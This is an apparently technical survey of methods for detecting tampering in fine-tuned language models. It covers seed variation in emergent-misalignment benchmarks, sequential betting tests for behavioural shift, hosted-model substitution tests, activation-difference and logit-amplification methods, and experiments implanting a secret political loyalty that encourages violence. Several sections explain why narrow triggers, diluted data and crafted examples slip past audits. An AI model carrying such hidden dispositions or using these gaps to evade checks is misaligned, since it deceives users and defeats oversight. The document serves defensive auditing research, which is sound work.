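Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the first reported case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. The search found no run-to-run standard deviation for this effect either.

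The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues is large, but it does not measure seed variation because they trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The tests had 3,202 items, with ten answers to each open-ended prompt.

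For a behavior whose rate rises from r to r′, they report the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A Δ of 1 means that the fine-tuned model always shows the behavior. The formula adjusts for common behaviors having less room to increase, but it also magnifies noise in their rates. A rise from 70% to 73% gives Δ = 0.10, about the same as a rise from 2% to 12%. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates of 46% to 70%, so small chance changes in its rate can produce sizable values of Δ.

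Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Seed variation can't plausibly explain a gap that large, although Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, which may account for part of its score. Differences in the middle of the ranking are less certain. Domingues and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220) as different because their 95% intervals don't overlap. They computed those intervals by resampling the test items, and they acknowledge that this omits training variation. If each fine-tuned model's average shift had a run-to-run standard deviation of just 0.02, the gap of 0.016 would be on the border of what chance could produce.

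They also tested whether models with the same score on eight widely used open-ended questions behaved alike. In 68% of such pairs, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. When they measured one fine-tuned model on different random samples of the test items, the largest difference was typically 0.07. The choice of items therefore does not explain the differences between models, but this null comparison leaves out the run effect.

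For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers and the same seed. They argue that the shared seed rules out training randomness as a cause of the difference between the two models. This is too strong, because the answers change every weight update, and the two runs can respond differently to the same data order. Still, the controls showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning rarely produces large shifts. How much the misaligned models would vary across seeds remains unknown.

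Minor properties of the data, such as answer length, can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues equalized the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again.

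Neither paper alone shows whether a difference between two fine-tuned models in the benchmark comes from the subject of the data, an incidental property such as answer length, or the seed. Controls with matching prompts don't rule out incidental properties unless the answers also match in length and style. Rao and colleagues tested only one base model. They also had no replicate runs, so the ups and downs in their misalignment curves may be partly due to chance. A reviewer should treat a shift in misalignment as evidence that the data or training changed, but not necessarily that the data is harmful.

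Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide indirect evidence that some apparent differences between runs are evaluation noise. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs in which one run had learned the training data better yet stayed better aligned. The largest such difference shrank as they collected more test answers, whereas a real difference would have leveled off above zero. However, they varied the schedule rather than the seed, and their measure ignores pairs in which the run that learned more was less aligned.

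Misalignment rates, like refusal rates, depend heavily on the choice of questions. Haseeb and Tahir's model trained on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on 168 prompts and 38.9% of the time on a separate set of nine.

### Rare behaviors

Most of these behaviors are rare in ordinary assistants, and the rarer a behavior is, the larger the sampling noise is relative to its rate. For a behavior with rate p, the standard deviation of the rate measured from N independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/N), which shrinks more slowly than p as p approaches zero.

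The run effect probably follows a similar pattern. Suppose the behavior occurs at rate p, and a new seed shifts its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount with standard deviation d. The standard deviation of the rate is then about p(1 − p)d, or about (1 − p)d as a fraction of the rate. The table shows the results for an invented d of 0.3 and a test with 1,000 answers.

| Rate | Run effect (points) | Answer noise (points) | Total (points) | Total relative to the rate |
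|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 15% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 104% |

Ratios between low rates are unreliable. If an unaltered model's true rate of bad answers is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 answers will contain one bad answer on average, but random variation in the answers will produce three or more in 8% of such tests. A report that the behavior "tripled" would therefore be very little evidence that the model had changed.

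Tampering that raises a behavior's rate by a given number of percentage points is, however, easier to detect when the behavior is rare. With many replicates, under these assumptions, a reviewer would flag a rise from 1% to 4% about 95% of the time, but a rise from 50% to 53% only about 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. Africa and Mani's results are consistent with this. Their models' average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 out of 1 after consistency training, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs.

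The advantage holds only if unaltered runs almost never show the behavior. A small set of replicates will probably miss a rare seed that produces the behavior, just as it would probably miss an occasional failed run.

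## Statistical tests that compare two checkpoints

The thresholds described so far apply when the reviewer fixes the number of prompts before testing. Reviewers can often use fewer prompts by checking the answers as they arrive and stopping once the difference is clear, but an ordinary significance test then raises far too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated an uncorrected test at the 5% level after every observation, on streams of scores in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

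*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows continuous checking. It measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets that the two models' scores can be told apart.

### How the test works

1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The older model's score is b and the newer model's is b′.
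2. A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2. The network learns only from earlier prompts. Its training favors high numbers for scores typical of the older model and low numbers for scores typical of the newer one.
3. The test multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate, the test flags a change. At a rate of 5%, this happens at a wealth of 20. Otherwise the network also trains on the new scores, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

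In practice, Richter and colleagues process prompts in batches and update the network after each batch.

Suppose the network assigns 0.1 to mild answers and −0.1 to toxic ones. The wealth rises by 20% when only the newer model's answer is toxic, falls by 20% when only the older model's is, and otherwise stays the same. If the first case occurs on 30% of prompts and the second on 10%, the wealth typically grows by 3.3% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 93 prompts. If the models are identical, the two cases are equally likely, so the expected change in wealth is zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes this as a game that is fair when nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

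The reviewer can stop at any time because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the models are identical and the reviewer stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Let P be the probability that it ever does. Wealth is never negative, so its average at the end is at least 20P. That average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so P is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, lets the reviewer check the wealth after every prompt, stop early, or add more prompts the next day.

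However, it does not allow the reviewer to start over. Resetting the wealth to 1 after a losing streak begins a new test with its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and so does testing each new checkpoint in a series.

### The tolerance

A reviewer may want to ignore small changes. The test allows this through a tolerance, ε, and divides the factor for every prompt by e^ε. It then flags a change only if there is evidence that the distance between the two models' scores exceeds ε. The distance is

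D = the largest possible value of E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)]

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and the maximum is over all the networks that the test could use. If D is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bound on false alarms still holds.

For a score that is either 0 or 1, such as refusal, D is 2q times the difference between the two rates. When q is close to 1/2, the drop from 81% to 78% in the opening example gives a distance of almost 0.03. For graded scores, D can also reflect a change in the spread or the extremes when the average stays the same. But D doesn't depend on which prompt received which score, so two models that refuse equally often have a distance of zero even if they refuse different prompts. Richter and colleagues caution that the test isn't designed for backdoors, which affect behavior only on rare trigger inputs.

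The tolerance makes the test less sensitive than the definition suggests. Wealth grows in the long run only if the growth rate per prompt, which is the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), exceeds ε. This rate never exceeds D and is much smaller than D for small changes. If the two models' answers are independent, the best bet on the three-point drop has a growth rate of 0.0014. With no tolerance, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 2,200 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it would tend to shrink however many prompts the reviewer used, even though D is nearly eight times the tolerance.

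Richter and colleagues treat "D exceeds ε" and "the growth rate exceeds ε" as equivalent, which is true when ε is zero but not in general. They partly avoid the problem in their experiments by estimating distances from the geometric mean of the factors, which reflects the growth rate. Their reported tolerances are therefore easier to interpret as growth rates than as values of D, but the 5% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to a tolerance chosen this way.

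### What the experiments found

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a tool that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. All the training answers were harmful, so an insider who adds a few hundred harmful examples to an ordinary dataset would probably cause a smaller shift.

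The false-alarm test compared two sets of samples from each original model, drawn with different sampling seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. But each model was tested only 24 times, and even zero alarms in 24 tests is compatible with a true rate of almost 12%, so the mathematical bound is stronger evidence than the experiment. In a similar check of the ten altered Llama checkpoints, one had a false-alarm rate of 8% and the others had no false alarms. The total was two alarms in 240 tests, well within the guaranteed rate.

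The next experiment used five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and writing code. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five versions every time. The fine-tuning had raised average toxicity, so these were not false alarms in the statistical sense. But the increase was unintended, and a reviewer looking for sabotage would have investigated five harmless training runs.

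The tolerances came from changes that an auditor might consider acceptable, or from a reference model with a known difference.

| Tolerance | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Toxicity of Llama 3 8B under two sets of sampling settings | Flagged all five fine-tuned versions |
| 0.0072 | Translation by Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in the prompt | Flagged Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every test after 100 samples |
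| 0.0604 | The same translation comparison for Llama 3 70B | Did not flag Aya-23-35B in ten tests of up to 600 samples |
| 0.076 | Toxicity of Llama 3 8B and a version trained to refuse less | The upper end of the toxicity tests, where detection rates were lower |

The two sets of sampling settings behind the lowest tolerance differed considerably. Their temperatures were 0.7 and 1.2, and they also differed in maximum answer length and in how many unlikely tokens they excluded. The tolerance depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the translation results, adding worked examples changed the larger model's scores so much that the tolerance was eight times as high.

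For one of the fine-tuned models, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 repetitions at two tolerances that should have covered the model's estimated distance. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that figure is for exactly three alarms. The probability of three or more is about 12%, so chance could easily explain the result. The way they estimated the distance could also have contributed.

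### Unchanged weights and replicate runs

These false-alarm experiments all compared a model with itself, so the 5% rate applies to unchanged weights and does not account for the run effect. If the tolerance is zero, the test counts any difference in scores between two replicate runs as a change, and under Richter and colleagues' assumptions it will eventually detect that difference.

In the running example, the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.7 points, so the difference between two replicate runs' true refusal rates has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 4,000 prompts, the best possible bettor would typically detect a difference of about 2.1 points, and about 38% of unaltered pairs differ by more than that. A real network must first learn how to bet, so it would flag fewer pairs at 4,000 prompts, but the share would approach 100% as the number of prompts grew.

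A valid method can fail badly when its assumptions don't match ordinary conditions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a study of forecasting systems, found that one type of sequential detector raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often such a method raises alarms on clean data, alongside its theoretical guarantee. For checkpoint comparison, clean data should include pairs of replicate runs.

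### Setting the tolerance from replicate runs

Richter and colleagues based their tolerances on sampling settings, prompts and a reference model, none of which has a fixed relationship to seed variation. A reviewer could instead base the tolerance on replicate runs, though Richter and colleagues did not test this.

The reviewer would train several replicates of the older checkpoint from the same base model. Sharing the base matters because Chang and colleagues found that per-prompt profiles correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed.

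For each pair of replicates, the reviewer would run the test without a tolerance, record the growth rate, and set ε near the top of the observed range. These runs should use the same network and number of prompts as the final test. Estimates from different sample sizes aren't comparable, because the estimated distance can rise as prompts are added. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with its more heavily altered checkpoints, it kept rising until they had used the entire prompt set.

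In the example, 95% of replicate pairs have true refusal rates within 4.8 points of each other. If answers are independent, that corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.004, which is close to Richter and colleagues' lowest tolerance only by coincidence, since theirs describes toxicity. With ε set to 0.004 and unlimited prompts, tampering would have to shift the refusal rate by about 6.9 points for the reviewer to detect it 80% of the time. A sequential test uses fewer prompts but, like a fixed-sample test, can't remove the run effect.

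Five replicates form ten pairs, but because the pairs share runs, they contain much less information than ten independent comparisons. Ranking the models avoids estimating the top of the range from so few runs. The reviewer measures the distance between every two models, including the suspect, calculates each model's average distance from the others, and flags the suspect only if its average is the largest. As with the one-sided ranking of scores, a 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 replicates.

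Meister and colleagues set a partial precedent by using a seed-based threshold, but they applied it to how well models predict text, not to how models behave toward users.

A tolerance based only on seeds is the lowest a reviewer can defend. Developers usually change some data or settings between checkpoints, and such changes can shift behavior further, as they did in the five ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 3. An alarm at this tolerance therefore means that something other than the seed probably changed. To allow for routine updates, the reviewer could add runs with typical changes in data and settings to the null comparison. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also make a change hidden by an insider harder to detect.

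### Tests of hosted models

Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights, so researchers have developed tests for whether a provider has changed or replaced it. Tampering is one reason to want such a test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's assistant Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees.

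In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare answers from a hosted model with answers from a trusted copy. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. The trusted copy is Meta's published weights, run in either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and they flag a hosted model only if it differs from both. They flagged 11 of 31 hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024.

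The test can also detect light fine-tuning. It distinguished a model fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples (42 updates) from the original more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning in one domain can therefore detectably change answers in another, though the test doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

Chauvin and colleagues use the log probabilities that some providers return with each token. They send the single letter "x" many times and compare the average log probabilities of the possible first tokens. For the null comparison, they test the original model against itself, with other requests in the batch to create realistic rounding noise. They report detecting a single step of full fine-tuning on one example. LoRA was harder to detect because, in the model they measured, one step moved the weights about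 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

They then monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no confirmed list of real changes to check against, so they only counted jumps that were at least 12 standard deviations above a model's usual fluctuations and exceeded a minimum absolute size. A method this sensitive is useful for detecting changes to the weights or the serving software, but it would also flag practically any replicate run, because thousands of training steps separate the two models.

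Other tests use similar null comparisons. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a certified reference model, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a trusted provider. *KBF* (2026) counts false alarms when the tested model is the same as the reference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses conversations without a substitution, and its false-alarm rate was 2% to 7% at a nominal rate of 5%.

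None of these null comparisons uses replicate training runs. That suits the tests' purpose, because a customer who pays for a particular model should receive those weights, and a retrained copy would count as a substitution. But a reviewer can't use their false-alarm rates to estimate how often the tests would flag two honest training runs as different.

Even unchanged weights can produce different answers under different serving conditions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that distances between copies of the same model could be quite large at a reputable provider. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, one scoring method flagged every conversation when only the temperature had changed.

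*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a wider null comparison. It runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, such as temperature, default instructions and repetition penalties. For each combination, it finds the number of unusual answers that tests of the genuine model exceed at most 5% of the time, and it uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. Before counting, it adjusts for the overall temperature of the answers, so that a harmless change affecting every answer isn't mistaken for a substituted model.

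Across 26 honestly hosted models, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a provider secretly replaced 10% of answers, *API-TAIL* used 200 requests and detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test, calibrated on the same wide range of settings, never detected the replacement in the main comparisons. Widening the null comparison can therefore prevent a test from detecting the change it is meant to find, unless the test also separates that change from ordinary variation.

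In one setting, with typical user requests, *API-TAIL* never detected when 10% of a model's answers were replaced with answers from its previous release, as served on the developer's own platform. When 25% were replaced, it detected the change only 7% of the time. It may also miss differences between checkpoints, which are usually even more closely related than two releases of the same model.

### The cost of replicate runs

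Testing costs less than training. Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar each, and an *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes of computing. Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Each replicate, by contrast, requires another fine-tuning run, so five replicates take about five times as much computation as the original fine-tuning, and the 19 needed for the ranking method take 19 times as much, though none of them repeats pretraining.

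Replicating training runs is practical for small models, such as those Richter and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on a single GPU. But even at 1.3 billion parameters, Meister and colleagues, whose runs included pretraining, replicated only a small share of them. A developer with a much larger model can save computation by repeating only the stages that differ between the two checkpoints. For example, if both come from the same supervised model, the developer needs to repeat only the later preference training or reinforcement learning.

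## Experiments that implant a disposition and look for it

Replicate runs show how much clean models differ from one another. A comparison's ability to detect tampering also depends on how far a tampered model differs from clean ones. Researchers study this by implanting a disposition in a model and testing whether auditors can detect it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, implanted a secret loyalty, a disposition to covertly advance the interests of one person or group (the principal). Their principal is an unnamed politician. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user, even toward violence. In other conversations, it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant. This loyalty is narrower than the most serious case Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which a model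 schemes for its principal in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models lack the ability to do this.

The fine-tuned models were Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In 200 test conversations that met the condition, they showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. The rate was at most 2.5% in conversations that involved the politician but not the extreme intent, and at most 1% in conversations about other politicians.

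A judge model labeled these conversations and probably overcounted loyalties. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 labels by hand and found five errors, all false positives. Two of the errors were among 14 flagged conversations that met the condition, so the true rate may be nearer 60%. The close agreement between the three sizes is also partly luck, because each rate has a sampling error of about 3 points. This agreement doesn't show that a new seed would give 70% again.

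### How close the models stayed to the originals

On ordinary conversations, the trained models behaved much like the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the tokens of assistant replies in real conversations. For one token, it is

KL = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, P(v) is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and Q(v) is the trained model's probability. Identical models have a divergence of 0. The three trained models had values between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Even at 0.006 nats, a standard inequality guarantees that training moved at most 5.5% of the probability from some tokens to others, on average.

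The KL divergence is the average evidence per token, on a logarithmic scale, that a text came from the original model and not the trained one. At 0.004 nats per token, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 750 tokens of the original model's writing, if the measured figure applies to that text. A tester who can read both models' token probabilities could therefore tell them apart after a few answers, despite the small divergence. The tester might also be able to distinguish two clean fine-tuned models, but Lamerton and Roger don't report how far apart those would be.

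Their own results suggest that the amount of ordinary training affects divergence. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data in which loyalty examples made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%, and these models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition. Their divergence on ordinary conversations was 0.021 to 0.024 nats, about five times that of the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model. The diluted models had trained on much more ordinary data, which may explain the increase. If so, ranking these models by divergence would mostly rank them by how much harmless training they had received.

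### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. The simplest audits were static and used prompts written in advance. Their five techniques included asking the model directly about its loyalty, giving it the first words of a confession to complete, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times, which gave 150 answers per model at each level of knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the loyalty or acted on it.

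| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Three diluted models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can be secretly loyal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0.7 to 4.0 | 0 |

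The static audits found nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behavior. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful single technique was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 answers.

An answer counted as a detection only if it matched the implanted loyalty. A claim to have secret objectives wasn't enough, because models often invent such confessions under pressure. An ordinary model would almost never meet this standard by accident, so detection rates of 3% to 6% are meaningful even without clean fine-tuned models for comparison. A real auditor, however, wouldn't know the implanted loyalty and so couldn't check answers against it. Even though the judge model had the full description, about a third of its flags turned out to be wrong when checked by hand.

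Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model and looks for bad behavior. At the first four levels of knowledge, its scores for trained and untrained models were hard to tell apart. With full knowledge, they ran 20 audits of each of the three sizes of trained model, and hand labeling showed loyal behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of them. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared loyal in 70% of its audits, more often than its trained counterpart. The audits made extreme requests, and a small model that complies with such requests for anyone will seem loyal to whichever politician the auditor mentions.

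Lamerton and Roger controlled for this problem by repeating a static audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names in place of the principal's. They found apparent loyalty to the principal in 18% of 50 answers and to each of the others in 4% to 8%. The intervals overlap, so this is modest evidence, but the design is good because a general tendency to comply raises the rate for all five politicians and cancels when the auditor compares them. Much of the run effect should also cancel, because all five rates come from one checkpoint.

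### What is lost without clean replicates

Lamerton and Roger compare their trained models with the Qwen models before fine-tuning. They report no models fine-tuned only on ordinary data and no repeated seeds, so their null comparison does not measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning or the variation between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe repeated seeds as an experiment's control condition rather than an optional addition.

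The gap matters most for the Petri scores. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and some seeds may weaken them more than others. A model that appears loyal in 50% of audits shows strong evidence of tampering if clean fine-tuned models all stay below 5%, but no evidence if they range from 20% to 70%. The published results don't distinguish these cases. The small number of audits adds to the uncertainty, since with 20 audits each, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 31 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

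Clean replicates would also help interpret the failures. When an audit can't separate trained from untrained models, the loyalty may have had no effect in those conversations, or its effect may have been smaller than the noise. More audits would help only in the second case, and only until the run effect became the main source of noise.

### Why rare conditions defeat averages

An implanted disposition that appears only under a narrow condition barely changes an average over many prompts. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises by 70 percentage points on 1 prompt in 1,000 and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.07 points. The table gives the number of training runs per side needed for 80% power, calculated with the sample-size formula and the run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points from earlier examples. The 70-point rise comes from Lamerton and Roger's results, but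 the standard deviation and the shares of affected prompts are invented for illustration.

| Share of prompts affected | Shift in the average (points) | Training runs per side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7 | 128 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 12,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.007 | 1,280,000 |

Each tenfold dilution multiplies the number of runs required by 100, and training 12,800 models to check one data file is impractical. In the table row with the fewest runs, a t-test that estimates the spread from those same runs needs three per side instead of two.

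With a single suspect checkpoint, the smallest detectable shift was 5.6 points even with unlimited replicates. To be detected, a disposition that causes a 70-point change on the prompts it affects would therefore have to affect at least 8% of all prompts, or about 12% with five replicates. The disposition that Lamerton and Roger implanted would affect far fewer, since few users plan political violence on behalf of one politician.

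The test set may not even include the condition. If it occurs in 1 of 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of missing it, and the altered model would then pass no matter how many times the reviewer repeated the test with those prompts. For the same reason, Richter and colleagues warn that their sequential test isn't designed for backdoors.

Averages work better for detecting a behavior that clean models almost never show. In 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts, the altered model in the 1-in-1,000 example would encourage political violence about seven times. If clean models never do so, those seven cases are conclusive, even though they raise the average by only 0.07 percentage points. The noise floor for refusals doesn't apply because this comparison counts encouragement of violence, not refusals.

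In practice, judge errors may hide those seven cases. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce about 100 false flags per checkpoint, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 14. People would have to read the flagged answers, as Lamerton and Roger did.

### Targeted probes

A reviewer who suspects that a particular condition triggers a behavior can test prompts that meet that condition. Suppose clean models show the behavior in 1% of answers to such prompts. The reviewer collects ten answers and flags the model if at least two show it. If the answers are independent, this test flags a clean model 0.4% of the time and almost always flags a model that shows the behavior 70% of the time. Ten answers from one checkpoint can therefore reveal a disposition that a broad average could not detect even with thousands of training runs.

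But a model like the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter one, which appeared loyal in 70% of audits, would fail the same probe despite having no loyalty. The reviewer can therefore use clean fine-tuned models to choose probes as well as to set thresholds, by running each probe on them first and discarding any that these models often fail.

The probe must also resemble the conversations that trigger the disposition, so a negative result depends heavily on who wrote the probe. Lamerton and Roger's three diluted models showed the loyalty in more than half of the test conversations, but in only 0, 3 and 0 of 20 Petri audits with full knowledge. If a model showed the loyalty at a rate of 3 in 20, the ten-answer probe would detect it only 46% of the time.

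A reviewer with no specific suspicion could search through possible principals and conditions. With 100 principals and 50 conditions, there are 5,000 combinations. To correct for that many tests, the reviewer could require four of ten answers instead of two. The Bonferroni-corrected false-alarm rate would then stay below 5%, and the probe would still have a 99% chance of detecting a model with a 70% rate.

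Lamerton and Roger consider cost the greater obstacle and brute-force search impractical even for moderately long lists. They run 20 Petri audits per combination, so the example would require 100,000 conversations. A large developer might manage that, but the search still fails if the right combination isn't on the list.

Checking the training data avoids this problem, because the examples name the principal. Lamerton and Roger had a judge model rate 100 random training conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating. They accounted for 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These counts are small, but one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. The method needs no behavioral noise floor, but it does require the complete data, and Lamerton and Roger warn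 that an attacker could craft examples that look harmless.

### Reading the change in activations

A reviewer with both checkpoints can also compare their internal computations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Their method requires neither the training data nor a guess about the condition.

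They run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they compute

d = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at a layer in the middle of the network. The average removes most of what is specific to individual passages. What remains is a direction in which fine-tuning has shifted the model regardless of what it reads.

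Minder and colleagues decode this direction in two ways. First, they insert d into the model while it processes a simple prompt that repeats words, and record which tokens the model then predicts. For a model they had trained on false advice about baking cakes, the top predictions included "culinary." In the second method, steering, they add a scaled copy of d to the model's activations as it writes. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice, it answered unrelated questions with calls to invest for high returns.

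The experiment covered 33 models with implanted properties, including false beliefs, emergent misalignment and a fondness for cats. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted tokens related to the training subject. An AI agent then received the decoded results and had to work out what the model had learned. It could also put five questions to the models from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the decoded results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

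Identifying the subject is an easy standard to meet, though. Only 30% of the models received a grade of 4 or 5, which requires more specific details, compared with 1% when the agent did not have the decoded results. For a hidden loyalty, the broad subject might be "politics," in which case the reviewer would know where to look but not whom the model favors.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its training error by favoring baking regardless of the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along d with the original model's. The model then predicted its fine-tuning data worse, and in two of three model families it predicted ordinary text better.

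Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents that taught a false belief and added varying amounts of pretraining text. Adding a tenth as much text weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2, although the models' belief in the false facts also weakened, especially in a Llama model. Models trained on mixed data are closer to the case that worries a reviewer, in which someone adds a few hundred examples to a large and varied dataset, so the 91% success rate is weak evidence about that case.

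Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues also examined three models trained on food, medical or satellite images and found weak traces that sometimes still revealed the subject. Nobody had hidden anything in these models, so they serve as informal clean controls, and they show that training data can leave a readable trace even when nobody has deliberately implanted a disposition.

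The main baselines are each model's average activations. They don't include the difference between two clean replicate runs, which isn't zero. Averaging over 10,000 passages reduces the noise from the choice of text but not the difference between runs. A decoding method that picks the top 20 tokens will return 20 tokens for any direction, including one that comes only from the seed.

Replicates could make the method more informative as well as better calibrated. If a reviewer compares a cooking assistant with its base model, the trace of the ordinary cooking data may hide the smaller trace of an implanted change. A replicate trained only on the same cooking data should have much the same cooking trace, so subtracting its activations from the assistant's would leave the implanted change plus the difference between two seeds. The reviewer could then decode the differences between pairs of replicates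 to learn what seed variation alone looks like. Minder and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the implanted change were large compared with those differences.

### Amplifying the change in outputs

Another way to find a rare behavior is to exaggerate everything that changed between two checkpoints. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies how models work internally, does this with the models' logits. At each step of an answer, the method computes

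amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

and samples the next token from the result. The number α sets how strongly to exaggerate the change. In terms of probabilities, each token's probability after training is multiplied by (probability after / probability before)^α, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If training made a token ten times as likely, an α of 0.3 roughly doubles its weight again. These effects accumulate over the tokens of an answer.

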